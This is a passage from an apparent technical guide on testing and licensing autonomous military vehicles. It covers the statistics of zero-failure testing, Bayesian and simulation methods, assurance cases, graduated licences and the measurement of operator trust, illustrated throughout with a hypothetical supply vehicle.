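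Users may also use a system for tasks it was never tested on. The department's example is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. Human crews could adapt their tactics, but an autonomous vehicle tested on American roads would need new evidence before it drove in Britain, where traffic drives on the left.

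In another of the department's examples, a vehicle that learns in service gets stuck on fallen branches and starts to avoid brown surfaces, which could later make it refuse a good dirt road. Learning from routine journeys can also erase training for rare emergencies, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Testers can run a fixed set of emergency scenes at regular intervals and return the vehicle to its last approved version if its score falls too far.

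All of this takes money and people long after the main test programme ends, and trials can interrupt the unit's normal work. The department acknowledges that current policy does not always support continuous testing and contracts may not provide for it. A programme that expects regular software updates should therefore pay for the test team, the simulator and access to the vehicle's data in the original contract, before the developer has a reason to withhold them.

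## How much evidence a test campaign provides

To show that it detects people reliably, the supply vehicle had to detect everyone in 299 encounters. A short calculation gives that number and the number of tests needed to rule out rarer failures, which soon becomes more than any team could run.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the vehicle misses a fraction *p* of the people it meets. It detects one person with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* people in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, if the encounters are independent. Testers want a vehicle at the limit to have only a small chance of passing. If they want confidence *C*, that chance is 1 − *C*:

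(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms gives the number of tests:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure (*n* = 298.07, rounded up). *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29, 299 and 2,995 such trials for limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. When the limit *p* is small, *n* is roughly 3 ÷ *p* at this confidence level. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses this approximation to show that a limit of one failure in a billion takes 3 billion tests.

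The 95% describes the test, not the chance that a vehicle that passed is good enough. That chance also depends on how likely the vehicle was to be good enough before the test.

The rule often rejects good vehicles. A vehicle that misses 0.5% of people, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 encounters without a miss. Allowing one miss raises the required number of encounters to 473. To give this vehicle about an 80% chance of passing, testers need roughly 1,950 encounters and must allow up to 12 misses. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) plans tests this way, limiting both the chance of accepting a bad system and the chance of rejecting a good one.

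Retesting weakens the evidence, because if a team runs the 299-encounter test three times and reports the best attempt, a vehicle at the 1% limit has about a 14% chance of passing. Newer methods use *anytime-valid* bounds, which stay correct even if the team checks the results after every trial and stops when it likes. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, these bounds increase the number of tests by only a small factor.

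Independence is harder to achieve. Suppose the team collects 300 encounters on ten drives, and the light on each drive determines whether the camera works. The encounters on a drive then succeed or fail together, so the team effectively has ten trials. Ten trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 26%.

The same problem affects safeguards. A camera and a radar that each miss 1% of people would both miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters if their failures were independent. If they fail in the same situations, they could both miss the same person once in 100. *R-BED* uses the worse figure unless somebody has demonstrated independence.

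### Showing that deaths are rare

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, applied the rule to self-driving cars. It treated each mile as a trial and compared the cars with American drivers, whose crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. The table gives the miles a fleet would have to drive, all at 95% confidence.

| What the driving must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
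|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than this, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Deaths are rare and their number varies by chance, so a test needs a very large number of miles to record enough of them to distinguish a small safety improvement from luck. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, showing it would take 215 billion miles.

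The benchmark is also uncertain. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and RAND testimony put it at 1.12 for 2015. Many injuries and crashes go unreported. Kalra and Paddock also note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, which would reduce the required test distance from 275 million miles to about 64 million.

The conclusion that developers cannot demonstrate safety through test driving alone holds for estimating the rate of deaths before a car goes on sale. It is weaker for crashes, where a large fleet could produce useful evidence in months or a few years. Driverless taxis now build up crash records in commercial service, but only after somebody has decided to allow them on the road. The calculation also assumes no prior knowledge about the car, although engineers will already have simulated it, tested it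 on a track and verified parts of it.

### Adding what engineers already know

*Bayesian* methods include that earlier knowledge. Engineers state how likely they think each possible failure rate is, which is called a *prior*, and then update it with the test results. If they consider every miss rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, the supply vehicle needs 298 clean encounters, almost the same as before. If they count its good simulation results as 100 successful encounters on the track, it needs only 198 more.

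The 100 is hard to justify. An engineer may have good reason to expect a low miss rate without being able to say how likely each possible rate is. When the tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on those probabilities.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that *conservative Bayesian inference* requires a much simpler statement. The engineers might say only that they are 90% sure the vehicle misses no more than 0.1% of people. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim. If the tests produce no failures, this worst-case prior puts 90% of the probability at a miss rate of exactly 0.1% and the other 10% just over the 1% limit, where an unacceptable vehicle is hardest to detect.

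Suppose the vehicle then detects 83 people in a row. A vehicle that misses 0.1% of people would do this with probability 0.92, and one that misses 1% with probability 0.43. The updated confidence is:

(0.9 × 0.92) ÷ (0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.43) = 95%

The number of tests depends strongly on the starting belief:

| Belief that the vehicle misses no more than 0.1% | Clean encounters for 95% confidence in the 1% limit |
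|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 10% | 569 |
| Zero-failure rule, with no stated belief | 299 |

Zhao and colleagues compared the method's results with the RAND figure of 275 million miles. Assessors who are 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers need only 69 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Assessors who are 10% sure need 476 million.

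The team must justify its 90% belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved free of dangerous faults. Such a belief is easier to justify for a simple runtime monitor that engineers have verified than for a neural network. The team must also avoid using the same simulation runs both to support the belief and as test results, because that would count them twice.

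The method cannot show that the vehicle misses fewer than 0.1% of people, however many clean encounters it completes, because the engineers never stated a belief about any lower rate. Failures also greatly increase the testing required. After 43 deaths, the method requires 79 billion miles to show that cars are 20% safer than human drivers, even with the 90% starting belief, while RAND's method requires about 5 billion.

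Assessors can also be less cautious than they intend. The worst-case prior for the average failure rate differs from the worst-case prior for confidence in a limit, and using one in place of the other makes the result too optimistic. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a related problem with failure logs. In its example, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A coarser log might record only "four failures". The paper shows that claims based on such logs can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to treat the missing detail conservatively, so recording the type of each failure is a relatively easy precaution.

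### Making rare events common in simulation

Engineers can also make a rare event common in simulation and correct for it afterwards, a method called *importance sampling*. Suppose a parked lorry hides a pedestrian on one trip in 1,000. The team simulates 2,000 trips, half of them with a hidden pedestrian, and the vehicle hits 20 of the pedestrians. Trips with a hidden pedestrian are 500 times rarer in real use than in the simulation, so each collision counts as 1/500 of a collision. That makes 0.04 collisions in 2,000 trips, or one in 50,000. With hidden pedestrians at their normal frequency, the team would have to simulate about a million trips to see 20 such collisions.

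The estimate is accurate only if the assumed frequency of hidden pedestrians is accurate. If a lorry hides a pedestrian on one trip in 50, as the service records showed in the earlier example, the vehicle will have one such collision in every 2,500 trips. The method also provides little information about dangers the team did not emphasise. The 1,000 ordinary trips without a collision show only that fewer than about 0.3% of ordinary trips end in one, and that limit is 150 times the estimated rate for hidden pedestrians.

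The simulated vehicle must also fail about as often as the real one. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that engineers still lack rigorous ways to measure how realistic a simulation is and to convert that measurement into a level of risk.

Mathematical proof can similarly reduce the number of tests needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* shows that if engineers prove the software correct for part of its use, the overall failure rate is the unproved share of use multiplied by the failure rate in that share. Suppose their proof of the rules for handing over control covers 90% of cases, and they want to show an overall failure rate below 0.1%. They then need to show a failure rate below 1% in the remaining 10% of cases, which takes 299 failure-free tests instead of 2,995 across all cases. They would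 still have to test how well the camera recognises people.

### Near misses and growth curves

Collisions may be too rare to count, but testers can estimate their rate from near misses, which are more common. Suppose past records show one collision for every 100 near misses, and the supply vehicle has 20 near misses in 10,000 km. That suggests one collision every 50,000 km. If an update halves the near misses, the estimate improves to one every 100,000 km.

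This assumes that the ratio of collisions to near misses stays the same. If the update prevents only the mild near misses, one in 25 of those that remain might end in a collision. The vehicle would then have a collision every 25,000 km, so the risk would have doubled even though the number of near misses fell by half.

Makers of self-driving cars have often reported *disengagements*, in which a human driver takes over from the software during a test. Zhao and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper that the disengagement rate doesn't measure safety. Drivers sometimes take over because they are nervous or the ride is uncomfortable, and they can miss real dangers that happen to end harmlessly. As the software improves, they may pay less attention and fail more often to take over when they should. A company can also lower the rate by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

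After an intervention, testers also can't observe what would have happened without it. If a monitor stops the vehicle and nobody gets hurt, the stop may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe checking this by replaying the moments before the intervention in simulation, though the answer then depends on the simulation.

*Reliability growth curves* predict future failures from the trend in past failures as engineers fix faults. Suppose the supply vehicle makes 20 false stops in its first 1,000 km and 20 more in the next 3,000 km. The total number of stops has doubled while the total distance has quadrupled, so stops are growing with the square root of distance. If that continues, the vehicle will make another 40 false stops in the next 12,000 km, an average of one every 300 km.

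Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted curves of this kind to 51 months of disengagements by Waymo's test cars. Such forecasts can help a company plan its testing, but they are risky as safety evidence because they assume that the latest change continued the trend. A bad update could make the vehicle far more dangerous, and the curve would not show it until failures occurred. The Department of Defense says that most growth models also don't account for changes in the environment, so a curve fitted to summer driving could be badly wrong in winter.

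### Why the mix of test conditions matters

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use or that engineers can correct for the difference. Suppose the army wants to use the supply vehicle in rain as well as dry weather, and rain falls on a tenth of its trips. It fails on 0.1% of dry trips and 5% of wet ones. Its overall failure rate is:

(0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 5%) = 0.59%

If the team tests only in dry weather, it will measure a failure rate of about 0.1%, roughly a sixth of the true 0.59%. More dry tests would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the true rate. Until the team tests in rain, it cannot rule out that the vehicle fails on every wet trip, so the overall rate could still be 10% even if the vehicle passes every dry test. The team can test the vehicle in rain, or the army can keep it indoors when it rains.

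The failure rate also depends on where the vehicle operates. At a base where a fifth of trips are wet, the same vehicle would fail on 1.08% of all trips. An operational design domain usually lists the permitted conditions but not how often each occurs. Statisticians call a list that includes these frequencies an *operational profile*, and a team needs one to turn test results into a failure rate.

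A test campaign without failures supports a claim only about the mix of cases it tested. For example, *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports that AI models turned written descriptions into valid engineering models in all 604 cases, after repeated correction. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is therefore below about 0.5% for cases drawn from the same mix of four AI systems.

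Difficult tests distort the rate in the other direction. A boundary search concentrates on distances where the vehicle only just stops, so the vehicle might fail half the tests even though it rarely meets such situations in use. Teams can correct for this by weighting each result by how often its conditions occur in the operational profile. They have no results to weight for conditions they never tested, so some existing test libraries will need new cases.

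In *scenario-based testing*, engineers choose dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. Zhao and colleagues also point out that a team may cover every scenario on its list and still not know how often the car will crash. Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make the car much safer. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Ordinary driving tends to reveal the faults that cause trouble most often, but it may take far too long to reveal a rare and deadly one. They conclude that neither approach is always better, and a team that needs to fix faults and estimate the failure rate will probably have to use both.

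### Unseen failures in learned systems

Neural networks make it harder to list the relevant conditions, because a network may fail on a pattern that no engineer thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) therefore calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next trial will reveal a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. The method updates this limit after each trial, and testing can stop once it falls below a chosen threshold.

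A simple estimate shows the idea. Suppose the supply vehicle's detector has five kinds of failure that have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 encounters. The chance that the next encounter reveals a new kind is roughly 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%. If the team runs many more encounters and sees only familiar failures, the estimate falls. (The published method gives a guaranteed upper limit, which is stricter than this estimate.)

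This gives engineers a reason to stop looking for new kinds of failure, but not necessarily to deploy the vehicle, which may still fail often in ways they already know about. In its basic form, the method also requires independent trials from a fixed mix of conditions, so it doesn't account for failures that occur only in rain if the vehicle was never tested in rain.

Other statistical guarantees can be needlessly strict. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one. The paper acknowledges that this may greatly overestimate the failure rate, so developers might have to retrain or abandon a system that is safe enough. Applied directly to the supply vehicle's 1% limit, the inequality would require 14,979 clean encounters. When each trial simply passes or fails, the zero-failure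 rule gives the same confidence with about one-fiftieth as many.

### What an update does to old results

Suppose the supply vehicle completes its 299 encounters without a miss, and then engineers retrain its person detector. They can discard the old results, reuse them in full, or give them less weight.

Discarding test results from before an update is the most cautious choice, because retraining can introduce new misses, as it did with people carrying boxes. But a team that updates its software every month and needs three months for a test campaign would never finish one. For a self-driving car, each update would restart 12.5 years of driving.

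Reusing the results in full makes sense if code isolation keeps the update from affecting the measured failures. Zhao and colleagues (2020) also suggest that a verified safety subsystem might keep a car's overall failure rate roughly constant while its neural networks change. They treat this only as a first approximation, because an updated network may put the car into situations that the safety subsystem handles less well.

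The simplest way to discount old results is to count each one as a fraction of a new one. If each old encounter counts as a fifth, 299 of them count as about 60 new ones, and the new version needs 240 more. But the engineers would have to explain why they chose a fifth.

Conservative Bayesian inference replaces that fraction with a belief that the new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death. Under the 90% starting belief, that is enough to show that the old version is as safe as human drivers. If the assessors are certain that the update made the car no worse, the new version needs no more miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million more. The same figures apply if an unchanged car moves to a new city.

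The new version could need more miles than the old one did because the assessors started with a strong belief that the old version was extremely safe, but believe only that the new one is probably no worse. If they have equally strong direct evidence about the new version, such as fresh verification of its safety subsystem, they should include it.

Engineers can measure part of the difference by running both versions on the same recordings. If the two detectors give the same answer in 2,995 encounters chosen at random from real use, they disagree in less than 0.1% of encounters, with 95% confidence. The new version's miss rate can exceed the old one's by at most the disagreement rate. If the old rate was below 1% with 95% confidence, the new one is below 1.1% with at least 90% confidence. This method works well for detectors but less well for driving decisions, because the people in a recording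 can't react when the new version drives differently.

For most updates, this comparison is a better basis for keeping old results than a general belief that the software has improved. A new camera or a complete redesign justifies starting the tests again. If a system learns in service, engineers would have to repeat the comparison as it changes.

The team can also limit risk while it collects new evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe *confidence bootstrapping*, a proposal by Bishop and colleagues in which safe operation on a small scale justifies the next, larger stage. After an update, the army might run one supply vehicle on a quiet route for a month before updating the others. A serious fault would then endanger fewer people, but the vehicle might have only a few dozen encounters with pedestrians in that month, far short of 299.

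## Assurance cases and licences to operate

The supply vehicle's team now has a hazard analysis, simulation results, track tests, a proof about the runtime monitor and 299 encounters without a miss. A base commander can't decide whether to let the vehicle drive from any one of these alone. An *assurance case* is a structured argument that connects such evidence to the claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use. If the responsible authority accepts the argument, it can grant a licence to operate, usually with limits.

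### A case for the supply vehicle

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a standard way of drawing an assurance case as a tree. A *goal* is a claim, a *strategy* explains how the claim breaks down into smaller ones, and a *solution* is a piece of evidence. Engineers attach the context, assumptions and justifications to the claims that depend on them. A small case for the supply vehicle might contain these elements:

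| GSN element | Content |
|---|---|
| Top goal | The vehicle stops for people in its path reliably enough to carry supplies between the two depots |
| Context | Paved base roads, daylight, dry weather, up to 30 km/h |
| Strategy | Argue separately about detecting a person, braking and stopping |
| Goal 1 | The vehicle detects at least 99% of people before they are within 20 metres |
| Solution 1 | 299 independent encounters without a miss |
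| Goal 2 | It brakes for every person it has detected while it can still stop |
| Solution 2 | The proof of the monitor's logic |
| Goal 3 | It stops within 14.5 metres from 30 km/h |
| Solution 3 | Track tests and recordings of the brakes |
| Assumption | The vehicle in service has the same software, computer and brakes as the one tested |
| Justification | Why 99% is enough on this route, and who accepted the remaining risk |

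The tests can support the 99% figure, but whether 99% counts as "reliably enough" in the top goal depends entirely on the justification.

It helps to draft the assurance case before testing begins. Tate (2019), in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, works backwards from the case to the arguments, evidence, measurements and instruments it needs. Goal 1, for example, depends on how far away each person was when the vehicle first detected them. The vehicle has to record the moment of detection, and the testers have to independently measure where the person stood. A team that writes its case after the tests may find that nobody collected these data.

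### Attacking the case

A *defeater* is a fact that would undermine part of the argument. Suppose the vehicle's computer takes too long to process crowded scenes, so engineers compress the neural network that detects people. Compression stores the network's learned numbers less precisely, which makes the network faster but can make it less accurate. The 299 results are still true, but they describe the old network. This undermines the step from Solution 1 to Goal 1, even though nobody has seen the new version miss a person.

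The team could answer it by running both networks on 2,995 recorded encounters. If the two always agree, the comparison described in the last section would show, with at least 90% confidence, that the new network's miss rate is below 1.1%. This falls slightly short of Goal 1, which claims 99% detection and was supported with 95% confidence. The team must either collect more evidence or weaken the claim and ask the people who accepted the risk to accept it again.

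Another defeater undermines the strategy. The hazard analysis found that the vehicle might lose track of a person who walks behind a parked lorry. All three subgoals could then be true, or at least look true in the tests, and the vehicle could still hit someone it had detected a few seconds earlier. The case needs a fourth subgoal about keeping track of hidden people, with tests to support it, because more encounters of the same kind would not help.

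The Department of Defense advises teams to develop the case alongside the system and to record possible defeaters in it, with their answers. An unanswered defeater should stay in the case, where the person signing the licence will see it.

### What AMLAS, SACE and UL 4600 require

Developers can consult several published guides on what an assurance case should contain. Two come from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers machine-learning components, and a companion guide, SACE, covers whole autonomous systems in complex environments. Underwriters Laboratories, a safety-standards organisation, first published UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, in 2020.

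| Guide | Scope | Requires | Leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | One machine-learning component | Six stages of work, each producing evidence and a part of the argument | Performance thresholds, and how much data is enough |
| SACE | The whole system and its surroundings | An argument that runs from the operating context and hazardous scenarios to design and verification, and covers operation outside the intended context | Whether the list of scenarios is complete enough, and how much risk is acceptable |
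| UL 4600 | A product that operates without a human driver, over its whole life | A safety case that addresses a long list of topics, an independent assessment, and indicators to track in service | The design, the test methods and the acceptable level of risk |

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies the six AMLAS stages to a car's stop-sign detector. The example is illustrative, but it shows where the process requires judgement.

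1. **Scope.** Engineers derive the component's safety requirements from the hazards of the whole car. The detector must recognise a stop sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
2. **Requirements.** They translate these into terms a developer can train and test against. The detector must score at least 0.90 on *mean average precision*, which combines missed signs, false detections and errors of position. It must keep that score across stated amounts of rain, fog, glare, obstruction and damage to the sign.
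3. **Data.** They argue that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. **Learning.** They train the network and justify their choice of model and method.
5. **Verification.** They test it on separate data, independently of the people who developed it. In the example, the detector's score falls below 0.90 once simulated fog passes a certain density, so they have to argue that fog on the car's roads stays thinner than that.
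6. **Deployment.** They put the network on the car's own computer, which may involve compressing it, and run the tests again.

In the first stage, if testers pool the frames from all signs, a detector that recognises 19 signs perfectly and always misses the twentieth meets the 95% requirement, even though the car would drive through one junction in 20. The combined score in the second stage can also hide a trade-off between missed signs and false detections. Paterson and colleagues therefore ask developers to show that the 0.90 threshold satisfies all three original requirements. It would be safer to check those requirements directly for each sign as well.

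Teams have applied AMLAS to pedestrian emergency braking, wildfire alerts and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. These projects suggest that engineers can follow the method, but they don't show that it prevents accidents. Its developers list open questions, including how to set precise safety metrics, justify the data and monitor whether the evidence remains valid. They concentrate on conventional networks trained before deployment, so a system built around a large language model would need more than AMLAS.

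AMLAS can't support a claim about a whole vehicle because it assumes that somebody has already identified the right system hazards, a step that SACE covers. UL 4600 covers more, including maintenance and the vehicle's behaviour after a fault, but a developer can satisfy it with a well-argued case for a level of risk that a regulator would reject.

### Licences modelled on human qualifications

An assurance case supports a decision about a stated use, so an authority can approve a system for some uses without approving it for all. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) proposes licensing machines roughly as states license drivers. A driver's licence permits a person to drive certain vehicles on public roads for certain purposes. It is based on several kinds of evidence, such as age, training, a road test and past conduct,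 and it doesn't guarantee that the driver will never crash.

In one framework, an authority licenses a system for stated missions, environments and ways of operating. Developers write a *dependability case* for each important property, with a claim, evidence and an argument. This extends the assurance case beyond safety to security, reliability and performance. The evidence can include mathematical proofs, test results, the system's record in similar conditions and earlier approvals of its parts.

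Testers use *normative oracles* to judge a system's behaviour consistently. An oracle combines a standard for good behaviour, a way of comparing the system's behaviour with that standard, and a score. It doesn't have to specify the best action in advance. For example, it is easy to recognise that a vehicle has got stuck, even when choosing a path through rough terrain is difficult. Some oracles are software, and others depend on an expert's opinion.

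Tate and colleagues give the example of a reconnaissance drone that struggles in high wind and near tall obstacles. Its first licence might cover light winds over flat ground. Separate licences could then allow stronger winds or tall obstacles, but not both together, and a general licence would come last. The early licences are worth having only if the drone can do something useful under them, in which case its flights provide evidence for the later ones.

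The Department of Defense describes a similar approach called *task-based certification*. Testers break a mission into tasks, set measures such as accuracy, time and safety for each, and certify only the tasks that the system performs well enough. The department presents this as a shift from passing or failing individual requirements to judging whether the system can do its job. This is a sensible way to decide what a vehicle may be used for, but the requirements still matter because a vehicle can complete a delivery even if it fails to detect a pedestrian on the way.

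The department admits that realistic scenarios take time and money to develop, and that scoring complex decisions can be subjective. The Institute for Defense Analyses, where Tate and colleagues developed their framework, notes that US defence safety bodies already act much like certifiers, but their work is poorly integrated with development and other testing. A body that first sees the assurance case at the end of development can refuse a licence but has little chance to ask for a missing measurement.

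### Extending the supply vehicle's licence

Applied to the supply vehicle, graduated permission might look like this:

| Licence | Permits | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet route | One vehicle between the depots in dry daylight, with an operator watching every trip | The assurance case, with its defeaters answered |
| Rain | The same route in rain, at up to 20 km/h | 299 clean encounters in rain and braking tests on wet roads |
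| Busy route | The road past the barracks, in dry daylight | 299 clean encounters in crowds, and tests of processing time with 30 people in view |
| Busy route in rain | Both conditions together | Tests with umbrellas, hoods and wet crowds |
| Shared operator | One operator for three vehicles | Trials in which two vehicles ask for help at once |

The speed limit in rain comes from the stopping distance. A wet road halves the vehicle's braking, so it needs about 23 metres to stop from 30 km/h, including its delays. It is only required to detect people at 20 metres, so it could meet that requirement and still hit someone. From 20 km/h it needs about 12 metres. Past parked lorries, where it must be able to stop within 8 metres, the limit in rain would have to be about 15 km/h.

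Rain and crowds need a joint test because each can make the other harder to handle. A detector might recognise hooded people when they walk alone and bare-headed people in a crowd, but merge a crowd of hooded people into one shape. The tests for the two earlier licences would not have revealed this failure.

Suppose that in six months on the quiet route the vehicle meets 300 people and detects them all in time. Added to the original 299, these encounters lower the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate from 1% to about 0.5%. They support a stronger claim about that route, unless the vehicle kept meeting the same few people. They provide no direct evidence about detection in rain and little about the barracks road, though the recordings would show how often lorries hide pedestrians.

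The licence should state in advance what suspends it, because commanders who depend on the vehicle will be reluctant to stop using it. Some events justify stopping every vehicle at once:

- a collision with a person, or a near miss that the safeguards should have prevented
- a change to the software, computer or brakes that the assurance case doesn't cover
- a fault in the monitor or in a sensor it depends on

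A single missed person is harder to judge. A vehicle that misses 0.5% of people will miss one or two in 300 encounters on average, so suspending the licence after every miss would repeatedly ground a good vehicle. The authority could set the trigger at five misses in 300. A vehicle with a 0.5% miss rate would reach it only about 2% of the time, while one that had deteriorated to 3% would reach it about 95% of the time. But 300 encounters take six months on the quiet route, so the authority would also need a faster signal, such as a rise in emergency stops by the monitor.

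Other changes call for a narrower licence rather than no licence. If the barracks move next to the quiet route, the army can keep the vehicle off that stretch until the team has tested it there. Tate and colleagues suggest that a growing mismatch between a system's decisions and its oracles could trigger a recall. In a companion volume, they add that a system that learns in service will usually need continuous certification.

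Changing a system's requirements can also undermine its licence to operate. Engineers then have to change the system and rebuild its assurance argument. A team with a clear assurance case can at least trace which claims the change affects.

### Cases that change with operating data

A *dynamic assurance case* stays linked to data from the system in use. In the earlier example, the supply vehicle's service records show that parked lorries hide pedestrians 20 times as often as engineers assumed, so any claim that relied on the old figure loses its support. The licence may then have to exclude roads with parked lorries until engineers fix the problem.

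Paterson and colleagues distinguish two ways of collecting such information. *Online* monitoring checks the component against its safety requirements while it runs, so that the system can switch to a backup. *Offline* monitoring looks for signs that the requirements themselves are wrong. In one project, an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer could correctly flag a tissue sample as cancerous but mark too little of the diseased area. An online check for wrong diagnoses would have missed this error because the diagnosis was correct. The designers hadn't identified this hazard and had to revisit their hazard analysis.

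An autonomous system can do some of the checking on board. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Collins and colleagues, uses "self-certification" for methods that let a system assess whether it is still within the limits under which people certified it. The term is a little misleading, because the system does not approve itself for anything new.

Their design gives the decision-making software a *safety model*, which contains the limits and assumptions from the safety case, and a *self model*, which describes the system's own parts and their condition. For example, a drone must report its status to its operator at least once a second. Damage to its antenna changes the self model, and a monitor determines that the drone may no longer be able to meet this requirement. If the antenna can still send but not receive, the drone can keep reporting and perhaps continue. Otherwise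 it can look for another way to communicate or, in the worst case, make an emergency landing.

The supply vehicle could use the same idea to refuse to start if its software version differs from the one in its assurance case, which would have caught the compressed network. It could also stop if its camera sent 10 images a second instead of 20. But it can't check an assumption that nobody wrote down. Fisher and colleagues expect engineers to write the first monitors by hand, because safety cases are long, informal documents that software can't easily translate into rules. Their paper proposes an architecture but doesn't report a trial of it.

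When a check moves from the test team into the system, it needs to be checked itself. Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the Boeing 787's position-reporting equipment. Engineers had built a test for misaligned data packets into the software that handled them, but they set no standard for how that software should behave and didn't monitor it during testing, so they didn't know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

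### Criticisms of assurance cases and licences

The best-known criticism of safety cases is Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review, published in 2009. It examined the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod Review found that preparing the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years, and they missed the chance to deal with the danger of fuel leaking near hot pipes.

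This is confirmation bias, since people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find reasons to believe it. An assurance case may even make the problem worse, because a neat diagram can make a weak argument look more convincing. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter safety cases that concentrate on risk. Recording defeaters and bringing in independent reviewers should also help, although the Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, whom the review criticised. Reviewers are useful only if they have enough time and knowledge, and the authority to refuse the licence. If the developer fills in the list of defeaters alone, it can become a formality.

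Numbers can give an assurance case more authority than it deserves. Suppose a case has 12 subclaims that must all be true, and experts are 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all 12 are true is about 54%. It could be as high as 95% if all the doubts arise from one shared assumption, and at worst it is 40%. A score of 54% would therefore depend largely on a guess about how the doubts are related, and the 95% figures may be guesses too.

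Tate and colleagues would like confidence quantified where possible, while the Department of Defense warns that calculating it for a whole case is difficult. The reasonable compromise is to give numbers for claims that rest on counted results, such as the detection rate, and to describe the remaining doubts in words. This makes cases harder to compare, but a specific doubt, such as that nobody has tested the system in crowds, is more useful to a commander than a score.

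A short qualifying test supports a much narrower conclusion about a machine than about a person. A driving examiner can infer a great deal about a candidate in less than an hour because people who drive well in town rarely mistake a red jacket for a stop sign, but a neural network might make that mistake. The Department of Defense acknowledges that human standards may not exist for a given task or may not apply to a machine, and its tools for using them are still in development.

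The comparison is weaker still because the software is copied. One bad driver endangers the people around one car, but a fault in the supply vehicle's software is present in every vehicle that runs it. Copying also has advantages. Results from one vehicle are evidence about the others if their hardware and conditions match, and engineers can send the same repair to all of them.

Tate and colleagues can reply that they borrow the form of a driver's licence, including its limits and conditions for withdrawal, but require far more evidence than a road test. That reply is sound for the framework as written, but it would not justify an authority in licensing the supply vehicle for the whole base after a few good trips, as it might license a new human driver.

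## Measuring how much operators trust a system

The supply vehicle's first licence requires an operator to watch every trip. The evidence in the assurance case is mostly about the vehicle, so a commander can't tell from it whether the operator tends to send the vehicle past parked lorries without looking or to stop it for shadows. To find out, the team has to measure how much the operator trusts the vehicle and how the operator acts on that trust.

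Trust is an attitude, so researchers can't observe it directly. Instead, they ask people about their trust, watch what they do, or record physical signs such as eye movements and heart rate. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) identifies 30 measures in use and matches each to a step in a process in which a person judges how trustworthy a system is, forms an attitude towards it, and then takes a risk by relying on it. Two measures can give conflicting results simply because they capture different steps.

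Definitions of trust also vary. In the literature survey that accompanies *Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?”*, about 11% of studies used Lee and See's definition and 6% used Mayer's. According to *Trust in automated vehicles*, a 2023 review, the main test of any measure is therefore *construct validity*, the degree to which it captures what researchers say it captures.

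### Questionnaires

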